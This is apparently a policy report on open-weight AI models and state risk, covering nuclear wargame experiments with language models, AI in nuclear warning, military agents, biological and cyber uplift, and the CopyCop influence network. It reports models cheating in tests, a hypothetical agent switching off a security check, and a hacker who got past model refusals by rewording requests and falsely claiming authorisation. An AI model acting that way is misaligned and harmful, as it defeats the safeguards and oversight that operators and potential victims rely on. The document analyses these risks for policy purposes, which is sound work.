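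Some models behaved very differently in different languages. In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Mistral's model launched almost every time in French too. A government that relied on English-language safety tests could therefore be badly wrong about how a model behaves in its own language. Touchent did not test Russian, Hindi, Urdu, Hebrew or Korean.

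GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments:

| Experiment | Models (open-weight) | Size | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 3 (0) | 21 games | 64% of sides played |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 (5) | 380,560 answers, including other nuclear topics | under 2% of escalation answers |
| Touchent | 9 (2) | 3,240 decisions | 93–100% of decisions |

The differences come largely from the set-ups. Payne's models played leaders trying to win, Touchent's could win with no downside, and those of Jensen and colleagues played advisers with an explicit option to do nothing. None of these figures is an estimate of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to real officers. But the experiments show that a model's advice can change drastically with details a hurried officer might not think about, such as a deadline or the wording of the question.

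In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries. They included a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which the three experiments from 2026 did not. It was the most violent and unpredictable of the five models tested, and a state that removed an open-weight model's safeguards might see similar behavior. Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with human national-security experts in a game about a US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. None of the 2026 experiments had human players for comparison.

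None of these experiments included a model that an army had fine-tuned on its own doctrine and connected to its own files. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system could behave quite differently. It might be more cautious if the doctrine stresses restraint, or it might be more willing to strike first.

### Would officers follow bad advice?

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's advice. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator, and some also had a computerised aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, those students responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

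Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew a little about AI trusted it too much, while those who knew more did so less. That is a bad sign for armies that are adopting AI quickly with little experience of it. But the study did not test officers who had trained on the system they were using.

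Training can worsen soldiers' overreliance on automated weapons. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. A Pentagon review found that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust its software.

Some evidence also comes from Israel, a state without frontier compute. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* and Local Call, citing intelligence sources, reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds approving a human target picked by a system called Lavender, although they knew it was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. Lavender is not a language model, but *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) calls it a precedent for the errors that could follow when armies adapt commercial models for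 targeting.

A head of government deciding whether to use nuclear weapons would presumably take more care than an officer working through a list of targets, so bad advice from an AI model may be more dangerous lower down the chain of command. A junior officer might have a model summarise hundreds of reports, then pass the summary on. The leader who reads it may not know that a model wrote it, and so would have no particular reason to doubt it. Officers below the leadership also make important judgements, as in September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false.

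### AI in nuclear warning and command

A typical early-warning system is already partly automated. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, radars track the missile, software compares the signals with known patterns, and officers decide whether to alert the leadership. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how the American system processes, verifies and presents this information.

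Even a good system will produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that during a crisis the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. The probability that an alarm is real is then

(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09.

If AI reduced false alarms to one day in 10,000, the probability that an alarm was real would rise to about 50 per cent, making the warnings much more useful to the officers. But they couldn't easily check the improvement. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers must train and test such software largely on simulations, which may differ from a real crisis.

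The seven states keep mostly secret how much AI their nuclear systems use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* states that integration is under way and that the safety measures to manage it are lacking, but there is no public confirmation that any of the seven uses a language model for nuclear warning or command. Automation dates back to at least the 1980s, when the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. Former officers have said that a crew in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

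Five of the seven states have made some commitment to human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The last column shows how each voted in December 2025 on a General Assembly resolution that demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. India and Pakistan are not among the nine states that the United Nations lists as voting against it. They must have abstained, because RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

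| State | Commitment | UN vote |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2026: human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Against |
| Britain | 2022: human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it uses | Against |
| France | 2022, with Britain and the United States: human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Against |
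| India | 2026: decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Supports human control of decisions on use and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it | Abstained |
| Israel | None listed | Against |
| North Korea | None listed | Against |

A vote against the resolution is weak evidence that a state wants to automate its launches. Britain and France voted against it although they had already adopted the same principle. The United States also voted against it, but reaffirmed in May 2026 that it would keep a "human in the loop". China endorsed human control jointly with the United States in 2024. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from a UN conference that repeated the resolution's demand in December 2026 (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

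The commitments differ in what they cover. India's applies to the decision itself, so India could keep it while letting AI filter the information its leaders use to decide. The French and British wording is stronger because it includes actions that inform the decision. There is no agreed definition of how much a person must do to count as in control. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds that states' positions and the key terms remain unclear.

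A state may even see an advantage in giving up some control. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. According to Payne, their earlier experiments suggest that an automated threat can be more believable because fewer people can call it off. The temptation is probably strongest for a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike.

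### What is known about Korea, South Asia and the Middle East

North Korea comes closest to a public policy of automatic launch. A law of September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law doesn't mention AI and could mean only that officers have standing orders. North Korea has announced tests of attack drones equipped with AI, and the website 38 North has described North Korean research that applies reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to war games. Nobody has publicly connected either with its nuclear command.

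South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it has a plan called Kill Chain to destroy North Korean missiles before they can launch. Faster AI analysis of satellite images would help South Korea find the launchers, but it would also give North Korea more reason to fear a surprise attack and to fire early, even if North Korea had no AI of its own. This is conjecture, but it follows fairly directly from the two countries' published plans.

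The documented uses of military AI in South Asia are conventional. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that India demonstrated AI-assisted targeting in its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. During the same conflict, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani airbase. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of them carried a nuclear warhead. He may have exaggerated, but the distances are short. Both countries have reason to want software that classifies incoming missiles, although no public source shows that either has put AI in its nuclear command.

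Israel, the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, doesn't officially acknowledge its weapons, so almost anything written about AI in its nuclear forces is conjecture. Its use of AI for intelligence and conventional targeting, however, is documented.

### Autonomous weapons that start or widen a war

An autonomous weapon could cause a catastrophe only if it struck something sensitive without a person's approval, the other side treated the strike as deliberate or intolerable, and the fighting spread to forces capable of mass killing. The Russian drones discussed earlier are fairly good evidence that weapons that choose their own targets are already in use, but the evidence for the other steps is mainly analogies.

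Using more weapons creates more chances for error. At a hypothetical rate of one serious misidentification per 10,000 flights near a tense border, 50 flights a day would produce one about every 200 days, and 2,000 flights a day would produce one every five days. Speed adds to the risk, because two automated air-defence systems could each treat the other's reaction as an attack and fire several times before an officer understood what had happened.

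The clearest case of partly autonomous weapons striking nuclear-capable forces involves Ukraine, which has neither nuclear weapons nor frontier compute. On 1 June 2025 it attacked several Russian airbases with drones hidden in trucks, destroying or damaging long-range bombers. Ukraine's security service said that operators steered the drones and that AI took over when the signal dropped. Russia's nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks on military sites whose loss would undermine its ability to retaliate, but Russia responded to this attack with conventional strikes.

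In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos missile into Pakistan. That incident ended even more quietly, as Pakistan didn't retaliate. These two cases suggest that governments usually avoid escalating after such incidents if they don't want a wider war. But this launch happened in peacetime, and the same mistake during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 could have been much more dangerous.

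Open-weight language models currently add little to this risk, because the drones run on small vision models that these states could train themselves. International rules will not reduce this risk soon. UN talks in November 2026 aimed for regulations by 2028, but Russian opposition weakened the agreement, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

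### Agents on military networks

A chatbot in a headquarters can only give advice, but an agent can also search files, write and run programs, and send messages, so its mistakes take effect unless somebody stops them. It could cause a catastrophe only if it had access to something dangerous and did something its operators did not want, and they failed to notice in time.

Open-weight models already sometimes act against their operators' intent, as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did when they cheated in tests. Each model pursued its assigned goal in a way its testers hadn't allowed, which isn't evidence of hostility towards its operators. On a military network, an agent ordered to keep a surveillance feed running might similarly switch off a security check that was in its way.

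An army that hosts its own model has to notice such behaviour and stop it without the developer's help. A competent army could do this, since it controls the logs and can shut down the servers. Knowing what to look for may be harder, because an army sees only its own incidents, while a developer can compare incidents across many customers.

Renting a model from abroad has its own dangers. Gupta points out that a foreign supplier could slow the service or quietly lower its quality during a war, and that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026. A state whose headquarters relied on such a service could lose track of the battlefield at a critical moment.

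Enemies could also manipulate the agent. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models give attackers new ways into military systems. Open weights make one such attack easier, because anyone who has them can calculate how each change in a message affects the model's response and search for a message that makes the model ignore its instructions. If India's army ran a version of Qwen, Pakistan's specialists could download the original and practise on it without India noticing. Fine-tuning would change India's copy somewhat, but attacks developed on one version of a model often work on another. Khlaaf and colleagues stress that attackers can also do a good deal against closed models just by sending them questions.

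The step from a misbehaving agent to mass deaths is the least supported. States usually keep launch systems separate from ordinary networks and require more than one person to authorise a launch. A more plausible danger is that an agent with hacking tools enters a rival's command network and the rival mistakes this for the start of an attack. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes such a scenario, in which Washington or Beijing has only minutes to judge the other's intentions. India and Pakistan could have even less time. If the agent ran on a self-hosted model, no outside company would have records that could help show that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

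### Could AI make nuclear war less likely?

People also misread warnings, and AI could catch some of their mistakes. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), sees benefits in using AI for tasks such as planning and predictive maintenance, and for helping people oversee nuclear operations, as long as people remain in charge of critical decisions. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks.

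Whether a warning system with AI is safer depends on how often the software is wrong and how often officers catch its errors. Suppose that officers working alone misread one serious warning in a hundred, that they always accept correct advice from the software, and that they follow wrong advice 65 per cent of the time, as Skitka's students did. The software then reduces mistakes if its own error rate is below

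0.01 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.5 per cent.

That may well be achievable for familiar signals. But a nuclear crisis is by nature unfamiliar, and software that is right on ordinary days may fail during one. Officers who have seen it succeed until then will also be less inclined to question it.

Better intelligence makes both sides safer when it shows that no attack is coming, but it can be destabilising if it makes a successful first strike look possible. If India could locate most of Pakistan's mobile launchers, its leaders would misread Pakistan's actions less often. But Pakistan's generals would have to worry about losing the launchers in a first strike, and might disperse them early or delegate authority to fire them.

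A doctrine that requires a person to authorise every launch offers some protection, because that person could stop an error. The protection is weaker if they see only what the software has selected and have a minute to decide. Having a second team assess the raw data without the AI would help, though several of these states may lack the time or the sensors for that.

The best reason to think the risk is low today is that these armies barely use language models for serious decisions. Russian military authors rate their own language technology as experimental, and nuclear forces tend to be especially slow to change their equipment. But bad advice from a model could lead to catastrophe even if no nuclear force installs one. A general staff would only need to use a model for its daily intelligence summary, which an army with a few servers could start doing within months, perhaps without telling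 anyone.

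## Do open weights bring biological and cyber weapons closer?

Open-weight models have probably made cyber weapons easier to acquire for states with few skilled hackers. The case that they have done the same for biological weapons is weaker, because the main experiments measured how much a model helps amateurs, not how much it helps a government's own laboratory.

### Uplift to a state and to a novice

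Uplift depends on how likely someone was to succeed without the model. For a novice working alone, that chance is close to zero. Suppose a model doubles it, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, and raises a state laboratory's chance from 50 to 55 per cent. The novice gains more in relative terms, but the state gains 5 percentage points and the novice only 0.1. With these invented numbers, fifty novices would add as many successes as one state programme. There are far more amateurs than states, but very few of either try to make biological or cyber weapons, so it is hard to say which group adds more to the risk.

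Novices and governments also need different kinds of help. A novice has to learn which equipment to use and how to handle it. A government has scientists who already know this, or can hire them, and they have time to repeat failed experiments. They are more likely to use a model to get through steps that specialists find hard, compare many options at once, or finish sooner.

A model can only shorten the part of the work that it helps with. Suppose reading, planning and analysis take up 30 per cent of a ten-year programme, and a model makes that part three times as fast. The programme then takes

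10 × (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 3) = 8 years.

Even an infinitely fast model would leave seven years of laboratory work, unless it could also run the equipment.

States with old weapons programmes need the least help with basics. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons after signing the 1972 treaty that bans them. The US State Department assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes today, which both governments deny. A state with its own experts and records has little need for the biological information in a published model, though the model could still save it time.

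A state that might start a biological weapons programme could gain more from open weights than one that already has a programme. It has fewer specialists, and a model could do some of the work of people it would otherwise have to train for years or recruit abroad. A smaller staff is easier to hide, and a self-hosted model leaves no record with a supplier. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could look for the staff or the model.

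However, most states with a good pharmaceutical industry could have started a biological weapons programme decades ago and chose not to. A change in what governments want would therefore probably matter more than a better model. There are signs of such a change for nuclear weapons. The Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026 Risk 3* (2025) describes a growing willingness to sidestep the norms that restrain weapons of mass destruction, and notes that the war in Ukraine has led some states to reconsider whether to acquire nuclear weapons. It is less clear that this extends to biological weapons, which are harder to use as a deterrent because a state can't reveal that it has them without admitting that it broke the treaty banning them.

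A government also has a strong reason not to release a contagious disease, which could spread to its own population, but one could still escape by accident. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the same accident with a contagious pathogen could have been far worse. If models lead more states to run such laboratories, or let existing ones do more experiments, accidents become more likely even if no government intends to use the weapons.

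### What the biology experiments measured

The largest public experiment on hands-on laboratory work took place between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, using a harmless virus, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

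Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The models may have helped people grow cells. Of those with models, 69 per cent succeeded at this task, compared with 55 per cent of those without, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

With only nine people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. People with models got further on average, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated the improvement on a typical task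 at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But even if models had multiplied the completion rate by 2.62, only about 17 per cent of participants would have finished.

Part of the problem was that the models often gave wrong answers on the task that required detailed genetic design, and novices presumably couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Trained biologists would catch more of the errors and ask better questions, so they could get more out of the same model. But they also have less need for step-by-step instructions, which the models did best. The trial doesn't show which effect is larger. Prior biology experience made no detectable difference to how much the models helped, but the researchers could check this only for growing cells, and 84 per cent of the participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience.

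The trial is fairly good evidence that a mid-2025 model could not turn most amateurs into competent virologists in 156 hours. We can infer very little from it about a state laboratory, and it is out of date. CAISI judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, several months after the trial ended. A state can therefore now host a model that is generally better than the ones the participants used. We don't know how much more it would help with laboratory work, because models had already scored well on written biology tests before the trial, yet they did not help the participants much.

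OpenAI ran a test that comes closer to what a state could do. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a private version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Many states fit that description quite well, though hardly any lone novices do.

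The altered model did better than the original on many biology tests but fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one biology test and did worse on the rest. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model from May 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached its "High" level in biology or hacking. This helped persuade the company to publish the weights.

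The test assumes an attacker with a state's resources but uses a danger threshold based on novices. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A model could fall short of that threshold and still save a state's experts months of work, or it could reach it by explaining basics that those experts learned as students. The written tests don't directly measure how much a model helps either group.

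The result also doesn't show that the models states can download now are safe. OpenAI was already treating one closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology when it published gpt-oss, and the best open-weight models have since well surpassed o3 in general ability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the rival open-weight models even at the time, because they did not also train those models for misuse.

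Government testers have published less about how Chinese open-weight models handle biology than about how they handle hacking. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July covered only hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not score whether the answers were right. Its finding matters mainly for people who use GLM-5.2 as published. For a state that hosts the model, the accuracy of the answers matters more.

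Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which makes the ability itself harder to recover. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related data sets for gpt-oss, but the model's scores on biology tests were no lower than its general ability would predict. Halving the data is a weak version of this safeguard, since the model still trains on much of the material. Removing more might work better, but it would also make the model less useful for medical research, and a state could try to train the model on the missing material.

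### Who gains most from hacking ability?

To break into a well-maintained system, a hacker has to find a flaw in its software and then build an exploit for it. Russia, Israel and North Korea have people who can do both. A state without such people has usually had to buy tools from a company such as Israel's NSO Group, which needs a licence from the Israeli government to export them. Both the company and the government can refuse such a sale, but nobody can refuse a state that downloads an open-weight model instead.

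A case from 2026 shows how little skill some attacks now require. Uren recounts in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* how a young man in Ethiopia used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The security researchers who examined his files found that he often typed vague requests and left Claude to look for weaknesses, write the exploit and collect the data. He told the models the companies had authorised the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past every flag by rewording the request.

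These were closed models, but Uren argues that the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight one such as Qwen 3.6. This is an informed guess rather than a test result. Even with the models' help, the man revealed his name and location by editing his CV on a server he was using for attacks. A government with inexperienced hackers might break into a foreign ministry and be caught just as easily, which could be dangerous if the victim is a nuclear-armed neighbour.

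The greater danger arguably comes from states that already have skilled hackers. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and work at a larger scale. If a state has fifty experts and a model doubles their output, it gains the equivalent of fifty more, while a state with no experts may gain the equivalent of five. The model gives the second state a capability it lacked, but the first could do more additional damage. The first state also has more options without open weights, because its experts can build their own tools or get around a closed model's restrictions.

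### Mythos Preview and the models that followed

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before others had similar models. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had autonomously found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

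Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence that June and found a real jump in building exploits, but a different result for the other half of the job. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about building exploits, Mythos Preview was roughly 7 months ahead of the previous trend (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

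The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Much of the increase may reflect the money spent on searching, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work. The security company AISLE says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic presented as examples. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

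For states that rely on open weights, restricting Mythos Preview could delay their ability to build exploits, but it did much less to stop them from finding flaws. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, asks whether limiting access to one provider controls an ability at all or only determines who can use it easily. The restriction seems to have delayed exploit building by about four months, until GLM-5.3 came out in August with a strong ability of its own.

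No open-weight model has clearly matched Mythos Preview, and the best was six to seven months behind the closed frontier on hacking in October. But a state doesn't need the best model to break into a badly defended network. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at the simulated 32-step break-in that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 started with access to the network, completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts.

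One success in ten would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 65 per cent for ten attempts and 90 per cent for twenty-two. This is a rough guide at best. After only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 40. The simulation also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while on a real network a few failed attempts might alert the owner and make the next ones harder.

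Closed models have meanwhile moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards switched off. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open-weight models keep trailing by the lag measured so far, a state could host a model with this ability by about mid-2027.

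### Attacks by states

The best-documented cases of states using language models in cyberattacks involve closed models, such as the Chinese group that used Claude in September 2025. This is partly because the developers of closed models can see misuse and publish reports about it. The victim of an attack usually sees only the malicious program or the stolen password, not the model that helped the attacker. If a military unit ran GLM-5.3 on its own servers, there might be no public evidence unless someone defected or the unit's files leaked. A lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that attacks using open models are rare.

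Automated attacks seem to be increasing. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites reports that suspected Chinese hackers had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and argues for more spending on them, so it has a financial interest in the threat being seen as serious. An autonomous tool could run on a closed model as well as an open one.

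An older case suggests what can happen when a powerful cyber weapon becomes freely available. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published a Windows exploit it had stolen from the US National Security Agency. About four weeks later the WannaCry attack, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used the exploit to infect more than 200,000 computers worldwide and disrupted British hospitals. North Korea already had capable hackers, who had stolen $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank the year before, but they still used the published tool because it was free and worked.

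Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry, so the victims were mostly organisations that had not installed it. That fix made the stolen exploit useless against every updated computer, but an open-weight model can still be used to look for new flaws after one is fixed.

Cyberattacks on this scale have been costly, but they haven't caused mass deaths. To do that, an attacker would probably have to disable something like a power grid or water supply across a large area for a long time, and prevent repairs. Skilled states have attacked power grids before. When Russian hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. Better exploits would make it easier to break in, but would do less to stop engineers from restoring power.

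### Groups that states arm or shelter

A militia can download an open-weight model without a state sponsor's help, so a sponsor cannot limit its supply, and copies carry no sign of who supplied them. When a state arms a militia with missiles, it can limit how many it sends, and investigators can often trace the wreckage. A sponsor can still provide a militia that has a model with servers, a safe building, materials and instructors.

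The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) began a project on this problem in 2025. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (UNIDIR, 2025) notes that states have discussed the danger in several forums, but mostly as a matter of autonomous weapons falling into the wrong hands. UNIDIR planned to study converted civilian drones and open-source language models separately because they need different amounts of data, skill and computing power, so a rule that slows the spread of one may not affect the other. Lopez Conte's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (UNIDIR, 2026) examines the growing risk that open-source AI will spread to malicious groups and why policy has not kept up.

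The biology trial is better evidence about a sheltered group than about a state. The 77 participants with models had a well-equipped laboratory, materials and models without the usual safety filters, all of which a generous sponsor could offer a group of amateurs. About 95 per cent of them still failed to complete the core tasks, but they had only eight weeks and no human teacher. A sponsor could provide years of protection and an experienced teacher, who would probably help more than a model.

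The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. It did make sarin, a nerve agent, and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo underground in 1995. A model that could find the mistakes in such a group's work would be more dangerous than one that only repeats textbook knowledge. The altered gpt-oss did poorly at finding errors in protocols, but no comparable public result shows whether the best open-weight models of late 2026 still have this weakness.

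For hacking, groups need much less from a sponsor. Ransomware groups have long operated from Russia with little interference from the authorities, as long as they attack foreigners. A self-hosted model could let such a group attack more targets with fewer skilled members. The government sheltering it could benefit from the damage and deny involvement, while the victim would struggle to decide whom to retaliate against.

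### Can poorer states use the same models for defence?

A government that can't afford many security experts can use an open-weight model to search its own software for flaws. Finding flaws is also the part of hacking where these models are closest to the frontier. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Anthropic's restricted model in targeted tests of finding flaws but was far behind at building exploits. For a few months in mid-2026, the best open-weight models may therefore have been more useful to defenders than to attackers. GLM-5.3 has since removed much of that advantage.

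Open-weight models can also be cheaper. On security tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the average cost per task at $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. A ministry could also run DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers, where the cost would differ, without sending a foreign company a list of its weaknesses. Unlike the customers who lost Fable 5 in June, it could not lose access to the model during an emergency.

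Poorer states also benefit when others fix flaws in the software they use. When a Glasswing partner such as Mozilla fixes a flaw in its browser, users in Nairobi get the same update as users in New York. A large part of the case for restricting a new model at first is that it gives defenders time to make such fixes before open-weight models catch up. However, the partners start with their own products, and nobody outside a country is likely to check the software that runs its tax office or land registry.

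Installing the fixes is harder. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to turn a published fix into an exploit, and a ministry took 60 days to install the fix, leaving it exposed for 30 days. If a model cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 59 days. To get back to 30, the ministry would have to install fixes within 31 days, and a model that finds flaws doesn't help much with that. GLM-5.3 has already turned several Firefox fixes into exploits before users received them, so one day is realistic for at least some programs.

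Many ministries would struggle to speed up like this. They may run pirated software, or software so old that its maker no longer updates it. If the software is proprietary, they can't fix it themselves even when a model shows them what is wrong. A hospital can't easily switch off a machine that patients depend on to test an update. An attacker needs only one way in, and can use the same model to look for it in every country at once.

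Even rich countries are having difficulty. On 22 June 2026, leaders in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). People began to call October "Black October" because so many serious flaws came to light that month. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mentions reports that emergency response teams were strained, but takes this as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now repairing software. That is a reasonable reading for companies that can hire such teams, but a state with only a few security staff gets the same warnings and has to ignore some of them.

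## What do influence operations gain from self-hosted models?

Influence operations can use far less capable models than hacking units need. In 2025 the Russian network CopyCop filled fake news websites with articles probably written by an altered version of an 8-billion-parameter model, which was released in April 2024 and can run on a gaming computer. Running its own model protected the network from refusals and account bans, but there is little sign that it brought in more readers.

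### CopyCop and its model

CopyCop, which other researchers call Storm-1516, runs websites that pose as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), counted at least 200 new sites that year, besides the 94 it had found before Germany's election in February. At least 141 of the new sites posed as French media. The network also began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

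The operators want their forged documents, deepfake videos and interviews with invented whistleblowers to spread on social media. They use a language model to rewrite articles from real news outlets as filler, so that a site looks like a working newspaper to anyone who follows a link to it. By September 2025, only six of 35 new sites with American themes had carried the network's own stories or appeared on social media.

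The evidence that CopyCop hosts its own model is strong. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates CopyCop's sites. At a round table there in January 2025, he complained that AI models had a Western bias, mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models on. In March, a web address linked to him showed the login page of Open WebUI, a program for chatting with self-hosted models. A French television interview later showed his script for restarting Ollama, software that runs models on the user's own machine.

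It is less certain which model he used. One article from February 2025 included a note, generated by the model, that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Meta gives March 2023 as the cutoff for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is close enough, since models often get this date wrong. Recorded Future then looked up the most popular uncensored versions and named two, Dolphin and Lexi, but popularity is weak evidence for a particular version. Recorded Future's summary calls both "likely", while its detailed discussion says only that CopyCop is "potentially" using one of them.

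*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examines which models the network used without relying on Dougan's statements. The study collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the sites, had several language models rewrite them, and measured how much of the text each model changed. A model tends to change machine-written text less than human writing. The results support the use of Llama 3 models but also suggest that the network used Mistral models. Mistral rents out models as well as publishing them, so evidence that the network used them doesn't show self-hosting.

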